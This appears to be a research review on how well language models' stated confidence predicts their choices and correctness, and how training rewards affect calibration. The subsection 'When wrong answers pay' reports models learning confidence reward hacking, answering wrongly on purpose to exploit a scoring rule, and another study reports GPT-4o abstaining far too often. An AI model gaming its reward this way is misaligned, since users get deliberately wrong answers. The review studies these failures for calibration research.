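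For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. Predictions were much worse for weaker models. Stated probabilities were relatively good measures of the hidden belief, especially in capable models.

The method allows for a model whose numbers are on the wrong scale. Suppose a model states a probability of 60% but turns down a bet at 2:1 odds, which is worth taking at any probability above 33%. Taken literally, the two answers conflict. But if the model always accepts the bet when it states more than 70%, its stated probability still predicts what it will do. Smolin and Wilder found that such conflicts were much rarer in the most capable models. For those models, the predictions also remained accurate for kinds of rules and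 settings that the researchers hadn't used to fit the statistical model.

Wang and colleagues found that models answered nearly every question whether the penalty for a mistake was 0.1 points or 100, which may seem to conflict with this. The models' stated confidence barely changed either, which was correct because the size of a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But they failed to use that confidence to decide whether to answer. The models in that experiment had to work out for themselves how sure they needed to be, and they were deciding about their own answers rather than about a patient or a player in a game.

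Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief can change considerably as it reasons. They let a model reason for a while, generated several continuations from that point, and compared the beliefs inferred from each. Their results suggest that a belief is sometimes specific to one conversation rather than held by the model in general. This complicates any test that compares a probability from one conversation with a decision from another, because the model may have reached different beliefs in the two.

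### When a model stands by its answer

Kumaran's June 2026 study comparing token probabilities with stated confidence also examined decisions models make about their own answers. Each model answered a question and then, in a separate request, rated how likely its answer was to be right. Later it was shown the question and its answer again and chose whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". It had not been told about this choice when it gave its confidence.

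Kumaran calculated one AUROC for how well confidence predicted the later choice and another for how well it predicted whether the answer was right. The decision–truth gap is the first minus the second. For example, if confidence has an AUROC of 0.70 for the choice and 0.57 for correctness, the gap is 0.13. The table covers four models that answered without reasoning first, each on two sets of questions.

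| Measure of confidence | Median gap | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ten labeled classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain" | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.26 |
| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.20 | −0.05 to 0.25 |
| Token probability, rescaled for calibration | 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.14 |

The figures for the 0-to-100 scale leave out one case in which Gemma 4 wrote 100 almost every time. Four reasoning models had a median gap of 0.16 on the ten classes, and the gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set.

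The main prompt warned models that it was better to be safe than sorry. Removing the warning cut GPT-4o's rate of "I don't know" on one set of questions from 72% to 35%, but the gaps remained. Stated confidence was somewhat informative about whether an answer was correct, and models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones. But Kumaran argues that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer.

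### A cut-off on an honest estimate

A gap of this kind can appear even if a model's confidence is only an honest estimate of whether its answer is correct. The graded model from the earlier examples gives 80% to five answers, four of them right, and 40% to five others, two of them right. Suppose it shows an answer only if its confidence is above 60%. Its confidence then predicts its choices perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.71. The gap is 0.29, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and acts only on its estimate.

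Kumaran recognizes this and tries to rule it out for the models that answered without reasoning. The analysis uses calibrated token probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence that its answer is right, removes the part of stated confidence that token probability can account for, and tests what the remainder predicts. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy reading of the same evidence, the remainder should predict neither correctness nor the later choice. For the ten-class ratings, the remainder predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, about chance. When the analysis instead removed from token probability the part that stated confidence could account for, the remainder predicted both correctness, with an AUROC of 0.69, and the choice, with an AUROC of 0.63.

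This shows that stated confidence contains something that affects or reflects the choice and isn't evidence of correctness, but that could be an error in a sincere estimate. Suppose a model overestimates the chance that its answers about films are right and underestimates it for chemistry, and its token probabilities don't share this error. The remainder would be higher for films, and the model would stand by more of its film answers, though these were right no more often. The remainder would then predict choices but not correctness, as Kumaran found, even though the model was applying a cut-off to a sincere estimate. The analysis rules this out only if errors in stated confidence don't carry over into the later choice.

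The results are therefore strong evidence that these models' stated confidence is a poor estimate of correctness, but weaker evidence that it isn't an estimate at all. Kumaran accepts that a badly calibrated subjective estimate can still count as confidence. If a belief is whatever best predicts a model's actions, the gap even supports calling stated confidence a belief, though an inaccurate one.

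### Changing confidence from the inside

To test whether confidence causes these choices, researchers can change the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. In steering, they add a fixed pattern to the activations and see how the model's behavior changes.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (March 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues steered the activations of the open model Gemma 3 27B to change its confidence. Their steering pattern was the average difference in activations between questions on which the model strongly favored one answer over abstaining and questions on which it favored an answer only slightly. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. Steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The researchers estimate that about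 two thirds of the effect came from shifting probability between abstaining and the real answers, and about a quarter from a change in how the model used its confidence.

This is clear evidence that the pattern affects abstention, but it is less clear whether it represents the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right. The researchers chose the questions partly by how much probability the model gave to abstaining, so the pattern may reflect willingness to answer as much as confidence in the answer. In the June study, Kumaran avoided this problem by building a pattern from Gemma 4's activations before any mention of abstaining. The pattern captured differences in stated confidence but excluded those associated with token probability. Steering toward low confidence still made the model abstain more often. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 already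 rarely abstained.

The March study also told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given percentage. All four models abstained more as this threshold rose, though Gemma 3 did so reliably only after the researchers reworded the prompt. GPT-4o was far too cautious. At a threshold of 46%, it abstained about half the time even when its calibrated token probability was 80%. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for token probability, although it was worse than token probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

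### Reading the activations directly

Even if a model's stated confidence predicts its errors poorly, its activations might predict them better. Researchers often test this by training a probe, a simple statistical program that predicts something about the text or the answer from the activations. Kumaran trained probes on the activations immediately after the model's answer, before the model received the request to keep or withdraw it. The table gives AUROC values for factual questions with four options.

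| | Stated confidence, correctness | Token probability, correctness | Probe, correctness | Probe, later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

The probes found more information about correctness than the models stated, but hardly more than the token probabilities contained. They were much better at predicting whether the model would keep its answer. In the March study, a probe of Gemma 3's activations just before it answered predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, and Kumaran and colleagues found no sign that the model had privileged access to whether it was right.

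In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) report a much larger difference between activations and stated confidence, but their main result is about detecting an earlier mistake, not judging the final answer. They gave small open models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. For example, a model finding the price of 12 boxes of 6 pens might be given a total of 73 pens instead of 72 and have to continue from there.

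In all five model versions the researchers tested, a probe could distinguish problems with a planted mistake from those without one, with an AUROC above 0.98. It also detected types of mistake absent from its training data. But the models' replies almost never expressed doubt. When asked to rate their confidence, the models almost always chose one of the two ends of the scale, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both ends.

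The same probe did no better than chance at predicting whether the planted mistake would make the final answer wrong (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). Even without a planted mistake, the four standard versions got only 23% to 31% of the problems right, and the version that reasoned at length got 13%, so there were few right answers for a mistake to spoil. The results show that the activations contain a sign of an error in the preceding text, which the stated confidence doesn't reflect. They don't support the idea that these models know their final answer is wrong and fail to mention it.

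### Information that the probe brings in

Even a probe that predicted correctness well might not reveal what the model believes. Yamin and colleagues object that researchers have to train a probe on labeled examples, and the labels add information from outside the model. Suppose the model is bad at chemistry and its activations represent the subject of each question. A probe trained on right and wrong answers could learn to predict an error whenever the subject is chemistry. The link between chemistry and errors would come from the labels, and the model itself might never use it to state its confidence or decide whether to answer.

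Yamin and colleagues also train programs on the true outcomes, but the objection has less force there because the programs' only inputs are the model's stated probability and its decision. If adding the decision improves the prediction, the model must have responded differently to sicker and healthier patients. A probe, by contrast, may find a pattern that the model's behavior doesn't depend on.

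Testing on new examples doesn't resolve the objection, because a link between chemistry and errors would also hold for new questions. A better test is to change the activations and observe the model's behavior, as in the steering experiments. Goel and colleagues tried something similar by having the model redo the earlier step whenever the probe detected a mistake. The probe then flagged 32% to 39% of these problems instead of nearly all, but accuracy didn't improve. They therefore claim only that the activations contain a sign of an error, not that the models use it.

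A developer with access to a model's activations can still use probes to catch errors, whether or not the model acts on the information they detect. The objection matters when someone uses a probe's success to argue that a model believed one thing and stated another.

### How far the results agree

Most of these studies found a connection between what models state and what they do. Models' decisions about patients usually followed their stated probabilities, a single hidden belief predicted most of the capable models' answers, and stated confidence predicted whether a model would stand by its answer. The clearest exceptions were small or less capable models and models that ignored penalties for wrong answers.

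Yamin and colleagues and Kumaran appear to disagree largely because they measured different things. Yamin and colleagues looked for information about the truth that was in a model's decision but missing from its stated probability. Kumaran looked for information about the decision that was in the stated confidence but unrelated to the truth. The same model could show both. For example, its stated probability that a patient is ill might omit some of the information reflected in its diagnosis, and might also be higher whenever the model is inclined to diagnose the illness, whether or not the patient has it.

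The events also differ, because whether a patient has a disease doesn't depend on the model, while whether the model's answer is right does. A model that has just chosen an answer may also be biased in its favor. The clinical study used GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, while most of the evidence from inside models comes from Gemma, whose activations researchers can examine. These studies don't yet show whether the gap between confidence and correctness is smaller in the strongest models or only on questions about the outside world. Running both kinds of test on the same models, with questions about both patients and the models' own answers, would help separate the two explanations.

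## What training rewards do to stated probabilities

A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether its answer is right. One likely reason is that most models were never rewarded for stating accurate probabilities. The usual correctness reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Some researchers have instead trained models with a calibration reward, which adds a proper scoring rule for the stated probability.

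### Why a correctness reward leaves the number free

In a common training method called GRPO, the model attempts each question several times and a program scores the attempts. Training then makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and that of below-average attempts less likely. If three of eight attempts are right, and right attempts earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.375. Each attempt's weight is its reward minus this average, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives +1.29 for each right attempt and −0.77 for each wrong one.

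An attempt that ends with "I don't know" also gets −0.77, so training discourages it as much as a wrong answer and encourages the lucky guesses. The stated probability doesn't affect the reward, so a model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.3 whether it states 10%, 30% or 100%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in this reward lowers the confidence stated with a wrong answer. A model that already tends to write 95% can keep doing so without reducing its reward.

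Training on human preferences can reward high stated confidence directly, if the people who compare replies prefer the ones that sound sure. When the reward is for correctness, it doesn't depend on stated confidence, so any rise in that confidence is a side effect.

GPT-4 is the best-known early example of a model losing calibration during training. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the model was well calibrated after the first stage of training and less so after the later stages, which included training on human preferences. OpenAI measured this using token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The results therefore don't show what a correctness reward alone does to a stated probability.

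Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, studied the correctness reward on its own. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on mathematics problems with its reasoning mode turned off, and tracked its confidence on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high school competition. During training, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The rise was probably in token probability and not in a number the model wrote, because the overconfidence figures reported with it match those the paper gives elsewhere for token probabilities.

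The reward should raise token probabilities. The expected reward on a question is the total probability the model gives to correct replies, so if there is only one right answer, the expected reward is highest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. This becomes a problem when the model is also nearly certain on questions it gets wrong.

### The same model trained with two rewards

The clearest comparison of the two rewards comes from Damani and colleagues, who proposed the combined reward of correctness minus the Brier score. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that had completed only the first stage of training, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which are mixed with irrelevant ones. They removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence to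 answer.

The researchers trained one copy of the model with the correctness reward. During training it wrote only its reasoning and an answer, and they asked it for a confidence number only when they tested it. They trained another copy with the combined reward, and this copy had to write an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a probability.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | ECE on unfamiliar datasets |
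|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The middle row is what a model would score if it stated 100% every time. Its confidence would exceed its accuracy by 1 − 0.63 = 0.37, which is the expected calibration error (ECE). Its Brier score would be 0 on right answers and 1 on wrong ones, which averages to 0.37. All its answers would tie in confidence, so its AUROC would be 0.50. If it stated 95% every time instead, the ECE would be 0.32 and the Brier score 0.34. The results on six unfamiliar datasets also fit a model that always states 100%, since accuracy was 53.9% and both the ECE and the Brier score were 0.46.

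Correctness training still improved the ECE on HotpotQA, from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose by 23 percentage points. Confidence rose too. Average confidence can't be higher than accuracy plus ECE, so before training it was at most about 93% on both HotpotQA and the unfamiliar datasets. After training it was close to 100% on both. Accuracy barely changed on the unfamiliar datasets, which included trivia, science and school mathematics, so the higher confidence made the ECE worse there.

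The calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. On the unfamiliar datasets it halved the error to 0.21, which is still large. Damani and colleagues found another sign of overconfidence when they asked the same question several times and added up the confidence in each different answer. If only one answer can be right, the sum should be at most 1. It was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar questions, for example when a model gives one answer 70% in one run and a different answer 60% in the next.

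### Information that the number leaves out

The correctness-trained model retained some information about its errors. The average token probability of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.69 for the calibration-trained model's stated probabilities. The correctness-trained model's token probabilities were far too high, with an ECE of 0.36, but they ranked right answers above wrong ones much better than its stated probabilities did.

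Damani and colleagues also trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to read the first model's solutions and predict which were correct. On HotpotQA, this method had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, nearly as good as the calibration reward. On unfamiliar datasets it did worse than the calibration reward, with an ECE of 0.24 compared with 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.58 compared with 0.68. It also requires training and running two large models.

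Rewarding calibration reduced calibration error much more than instructing a model to analyze its uncertainty. When the researchers gave the correctness-trained model the same instruction to analyze its uncertainty, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the calibration-trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still well below the correctness-trained model's.

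### The same pattern in other experiments

Several later experiments also measured stated probabilities before and after correctness training. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight sets each of mathematics problems and general questions (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). Wu and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Damani and colleagues ran a second experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems.

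| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Similar to the training questions** | | | |
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 40% → 63% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 56% → 73% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 46% → 57% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.61 → 0.53 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 59% → 64% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
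| Wu and colleagues, BeyondAIME | 29% → 36% | 0.63 → 0.56 | 0.72 → 0.79 |
| **Unfamiliar subjects** | | | |
| Damani and colleagues, after HotpotQA | 53% → 54% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Damani and colleagues, after mathematics | 48% → 53% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
| Wang and colleagues, after mathematics | 45% → 44% | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.64 |

Wu and colleagues used a smoothed version of ECE, so their figures aren't exactly comparable with the others. But in every case, calibration error fell on questions like those in training and rose on other subjects. A developer who trained a model on mathematics and checked calibration only on mathematics could conclude that the reward had improved it.

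The effect on discrimination is less consistent. AUROC fell in most of these tests but rose from 0.72 to 0.79 in Wu and colleagues' experiment, so a correctness reward doesn't always make stated confidence less informative. Because the reward doesn't depend on the stated probability, any change in how well that probability ranks answers is a by-product and can be an improvement or a decline.

### Whether calibration costs accuracy

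In theory, the combined reward gives a model no reason to sacrifice accuracy, but the proof covers only the best possible behavior. Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict during training. If a model is overconfident and tends to be surer of its right answers than its wrong ones, the changes that most improve accuracy also raise its confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it.

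In their experiments, the combined reward gave lower accuracy than the correctness reward. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-8B got 40.0% right after correctness training and 32.8% after training with the combined reward. That gap is only about two of the contest's 30 questions, but accuracy was also lower on all three of their programming tests, falling from 32.0% to 26.7% on one of them. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the combined reward gave slightly higher accuracy than the correctness reward, 65.3% compared with 64.2% on mathematics. Whether the combined reward lowers accuracy seems to depend on the model, the data and details of the training.

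Ma and colleagues' remedy is to reward the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the confidence number only for calibration. The target for the number is the average of the model's success rate over eight attempts at the question and the result of the current attempt, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Across five mathematics tests, the main gain was in accuracy, which was 60.8% against 56.5% for the combined reward. ECE was 0.13 against 0.14.

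Scoring the number by its absolute distance from the target has a theoretical flaw, because an honest report doesn't always earn the highest expected reward. Suppose a model solves a question 70% of the time and can't tell which attempts are right. The target is then 85% for the right attempts and 35% for the wrong ones. The expected distance is smallest if the model reports the median target, 85%, rather than the honest 70%. The low measured error suggests that this mattered little in practice.

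### When wrong answers pay

Rewarding a model on the Brier score alone is a worse design, because a wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score, which can teach the model to answer wrongly on purpose. Damani and colleagues had warned of this. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed it happening on ordinary datasets and called it confidence reward hacking.

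They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, with different rewards. The table shows its accuracy on HotpotQA questions with two paragraphs removed at random. Hard questions lost more of the evidence.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
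| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone, with its sign reversed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier score has the same effect on the best strategy as halving the point for correctness. With either change, a deliberately wrong answer earns more reward than the best real answer whenever the real answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. With log loss the threshold is about 65%, and accuracy fell further. In both cases the relative fall was largest on the hard questions, where the chance of being right is most likely to be below the threshold.

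Some of the models' replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The researchers marked these replies as wrong, but they amount to abstaining, and they earn a reward of 0, as abstaining does under negative marking. The doubled Brier score works like an unannounced confidence target of 50%. A developer who wants the model's best guess on every question would still regard these replies as failures, and one can't tell from the lower accuracy whether the model could still answer if forced to.

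The theory doesn't predict exactly when hacking will occur. On BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, the doubled Brier score had almost no effect, even on hard problems that the model solved only about a third of the time. On DeepMath, accuracy fell to nearly zero at every level of difficulty, although the model trained for correctness solved 53% of the easy problems. Tan and colleagues don't explain this difference.

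A much smaller weight on log loss avoided the problem. With log loss multiplied by about 0.19, accuracy on every dataset stayed close to the level reached with the correctness reward. This agrees with the theory, since at that weight a wrong answer doesn't earn a higher reward than a correct one as long as the stated probability stays between about 0.5% and 99.5%.

### Rewards that favor over- or underconfidence

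Two rewards can have the same best report but penalize mistakes differently. This difference doesn't matter for a model that always gives the best report. Real training doesn't achieve that, and a trained model may err in the direction that is penalized less.

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The table shows how much expected reward a model loses by stating 90% or 50% instead of 70%, under four rewards that Tan and colleagues tested. Each reward is 1 for a right answer stated at 100% and 0 for a wrong answer stated at 0%.

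| Reward | Loss from stating 90% | Loss from stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| A reward designed to favor overconfidence | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| A reward that favors underconfidence | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The last of these is the reward that comes from averaging negative marking over all confidence targets without rescaling. Overstating the probability by 20 points reduces the reward nearly three times as much as understating it by 20, so a model that is unsure of its chances does better to understate them.

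Tan and colleagues tested eight rewards along this range on three small models. The models' average overconfidence generally followed the predicted order, with correctness-only training producing the most and rewards near the other end producing less. The exception was a model that often failed to give its answers in the required format.

A developer could use this to make a medical assistant lean toward caution. But the reward that most favors underconfidence came with much lower accuracy on DeepMath, where Qwen 2.5 3B solved 33% of the easy problems, compared with 53% after correctness training. On the other datasets, accuracy differed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. In theory, the best real answer earns the highest expected reward, so the loss on DeepMath must come from how the training went rather than from an incentive to answer wrongly.

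### Too few numbers to learn from

A well-designed reward can teach a model to state low confidence only if the model sometimes does so already. Wang and colleagues had three open models attempt many mathematics problems ten times each and state their confidence in each attempt, before any calibration training. The models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of replies, and they gave the same few high values to wrong answers as to right ones.

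This slows learning, because a training method that compares attempts can only reinforce what it has observed. If a model writes a given number with probability *π*, the push toward that number is

*π*(reward for that number − average reward).

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 99 runs out of 100 and 30% in the other one. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.63 for stating 95% and 0.21 for stating 30%. But training pushes the model only weakly toward 30%, because the push is the probability of stating 30% times its advantage over the model's average score, or 0.01 × 0.418 = 0.004. If the model stated each number half the time, the push would be 0.106, about 25 times as strong. At the original rate of 1 in 100, if the model makes eight attempts per question, there is a 92% chance that none of them will state 30%.

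When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the combined reward, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model's stated confidence moved between a few high values, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

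Their solution is to add an earlier training stage that teaches the model to write a wider range of numbers. The model attempts each question 50 times, and the target for each attempt is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the attempt's own mark, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, the target is 80% for a right attempt and 30% for a wrong one. Because the model gets many questions right every time or wrong every time, 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, so the researchers select equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns confidence from all the attempts but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

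| | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 64.2% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Calibration reward | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Extra stage, then calibration reward | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The extra stage also improved four other calibration methods. By itself, without the calibration reward, it gave an ECE of 0.14 on mathematics but an AUROC of only 0.61 on other subjects, lower than before any training. The model had learned to be less confident overall, but on unfamiliar subjects it was no better at assigning lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones.

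Fan and colleagues found the same crowding and propose giving up the written number. They calculate the effective number of values a model uses as 1/Σ*pᵥ*², where *pᵥ* is the share of replies with value *v*. A model that writes three values 50%, 30% and 20% of the time effectively uses 2.6 values. This number was below ten for every model they trained to write a number, including two trained for calibration.

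Fan and colleagues instead reserve two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and calculate the confidence from their relative probabilities, as P(True) does with the replies "True" and "False". The result can take any value, and training can adjust it directly, even if the model never happens to write a better number. This method also removes random variation. If a model alternates between 60% and 80% when it should always state 70%, its expected Brier score is worse by 0.01.

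They argue that changing the reward cannot remove the drawbacks of a written number, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that changing the starting point can at least reduce the crowding. The special tokens also have a practical disadvantage, since anyone without access to token probabilities would need the developer to convert them into a number.

### Training over many confidence targets

Wu and colleagues used a reward averaged over all confidence targets. With equal weights, this reward is equivalent to correctness minus the Brier score. Having the model state a probability worked much better than announcing a random target in each prompt. On BeyondAIME, accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 36.1% after correctness training. Calibration error fell from 0.56 to 0.18, and AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.90.

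They then tested the same model on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions on obscure subjects, although its calibration training had covered only mathematics. AUROC rose from 0.56 before training to 0.70, and the calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers even to subjects the model knows little about. The improvement in ranking partly supports this. But the model got only 5.8% of the questions right, so an error of 0.46 means that its stated confidence averaged about 50%. A user who took those numbers literally would expect roughly nine times as many right answers as the model gave.

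A second source of confidence transferred less well. Wu and colleagues' training method also trains a critic, a separate network that predicts the reward an attempt will get. Used as a confidence score, the critic's prediction had an error of 0.06 on the mathematics questions in BeyondAIME, compared with 0.18 for the stated probability. On the unfamiliar questions in SimpleQA, the critic's error was 0.67, compared with 0.46 for the stated probability.

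The researchers also trained models to state a probability for each step of a solution. No one had labelled the steps right or wrong, so the reward had to combine the step probabilities and compare the result with whether the final answer was right. If the reward multiplies them, ten steps at 80% give 11%, which may be reasonable for a wrong solution but doesn't show which step is the likely mistake. If it uses the lowest probability instead, at least one step must fall to 11% to give the same result. Measured against GPT-5's judgments of the individual steps, using the lowest probability gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for multiplication and 0.62 before training.

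### Training for several answers at once

A single answer with one probability still leaves out the model's other possible answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers in one reply, each with a probability. In their example, a patient is underweight, has a fever and coughs up blood. The model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%.

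The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the three probabilities. For an answer with a chance *p* of being right and an honest probability, the expected contribution is

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*)/3 = (2*p* + *p*²)/3.

This rises with *p*, so the model can't gain by replacing a plausible answer with one that is certainly wrong. A separate rule rewards the model for giving three different answers.

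On the medical questions, which can have several acceptable diagnoses, the new model gave an average of 0.77 correct answers per set and used 510 tokens. Three separate runs of the older model, which was trained to give one answer with a calibrated probability, gave 0.65 and used 1,378 tokens. But the first answer on the new model's list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the older model. On programming tasks, the new model did better on both measures, with 1.38 correct programs per set compared with 0.89, and a first program that worked 48% of the time compared with 27%.

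Puri and colleagues also report better calibration for the sets of answers. The training gets closer to a full set of probabilities, but what the numbers mean depends on whether more than one answer can be correct. When only one can, the three numbers should add up to at most 1. In the medical dataset, several diagnoses can count as correct, so the total can be higher. The numbers in the example add up to exactly 1, as though the three diagnoses were mutually exclusive.

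### What trained confidence follows on a new subject

A model can improve its calibration by learning which subjects it is good at or by learning to detect how settled it is on an answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to separate these two by training ten fairly small open models to predict their own accuracy.

The models saw multiple-choice questions on science, medicine or arithmetic and had to estimate their chance of success before answering. A probe read this estimate from the models' activations rather than from a written number. The target was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. Test questions came from different topics than training questions. Before training, the confidence the models stated in words had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy, while the probe's estimate after training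 had a correlation of 0.73.

The researchers then compared the estimates with a measure of consistency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the entropy of the option probabilities to its maximum. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. The invented models from the earlier four-option question, where the correct answer is A, show how consistency differs from accuracy.

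| | Probability on A | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (0.28 on A, 0.24 on each other option) | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Model 2 (0.97 on A, 0.01 on each other option) | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Confidently wrong model (0.97 on B, 0.01 on each other option) | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Model 1 and model 2 differ in consistency, but model 2 and the confidently wrong model are equally consistent. An estimate based on consistency would therefore be high for both of the latter.

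That is largely what Yax and colleagues found on unfamiliar topics. After one of the models was trained on medical questions, its estimates on new medical topics correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. They were high when the model reliably chose the same option, whether it was right or wrong. They never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from blind guessing, even though the model did worse than that on many questions.

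On arithmetic, by contrast, the estimates correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test problems were very similar to the training problems. When models trained on arithmetic answered science or medical questions, their estimates followed consistency instead. Across 38,581 test questions, the less similar a question was to the training data, the closer the estimate tended to be to consistency and the further from accuracy. The models also learned to follow consistency early in training and accuracy only later.

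This can explain why a model may be well calibrated on one subject and overconfident on another, even though it arrives at its confidence the same way in both. Suppose it states 90% whenever it is settled on an answer. If 90% of its settled answers about arithmetic are right, it is calibrated on those answers. If only 50% of its settled answers about medicine are right, because it learned some common misconceptions, it is overconfident by 40 percentage points. It would state a suitably lower confidence only for answers it wavers on.

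Asking again doesn't solve this, because a model tends to repeat an error it has settled on. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions, then repeated each question three times. Of the 17 wrong answers, 6 came back unchanged in all three repeats. The sample is tiny, but those 6 errors are the kind that a consistency check can't detect.

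Yax and colleagues suggest that consistency could be the best sign of truth available to a model, because a model has no direct access to the truth and may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. They connect this with Kumaran's finding that a model's stated confidence tracks its commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness.

Unlike models trained with calibration rewards, the models in their experiment did not write their confidence or reason, and they were trained by direct correction. They also estimated their chances before answering, so they could not check a finished solution. A model that reasons about an answer might notice some settled errors. Nobody has yet shown that calibration rewards teach models to follow consistency in the same way, but if they do, we would expect larger calibration errors on unfamiliar subjects.

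### How far to trust each kind of model

If a model's training rewarded only correct answers, its stated probability shouldn't be taken at face value. It may still rank answers usefully, as it did for Wu and colleagues, but this has to be measured by calculating the AUROC on a few hundred marked answers from the task in question. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, correcting the stated probabilities won't help, and token probabilities or a separately trained checker would be better choices. For example, correction would give Damani and colleagues' correctness-trained model a probability of 63% on every HotpotQA question, which would be wrong for any subject on which the model's accuracy was different.

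For a model trained with a calibration reward, a stated 80% on questions like those in its training can be a reasonable estimate of the chance that the answer is correct. In these experiments, calibration errors on familiar kinds of questions were typically between 0.03 and 0.18, though the higher figures would be too large for many medical or legal uses. On other subjects, the errors were mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, while AUROC was usually around 0.7, so the stated probabilities are more useful for deciding which answers to check first than for estimating how many are wrong. A model can also be highly confident in a misconception, so an important answer still needs an independent check, such as running a patch's tests or consulting a source.

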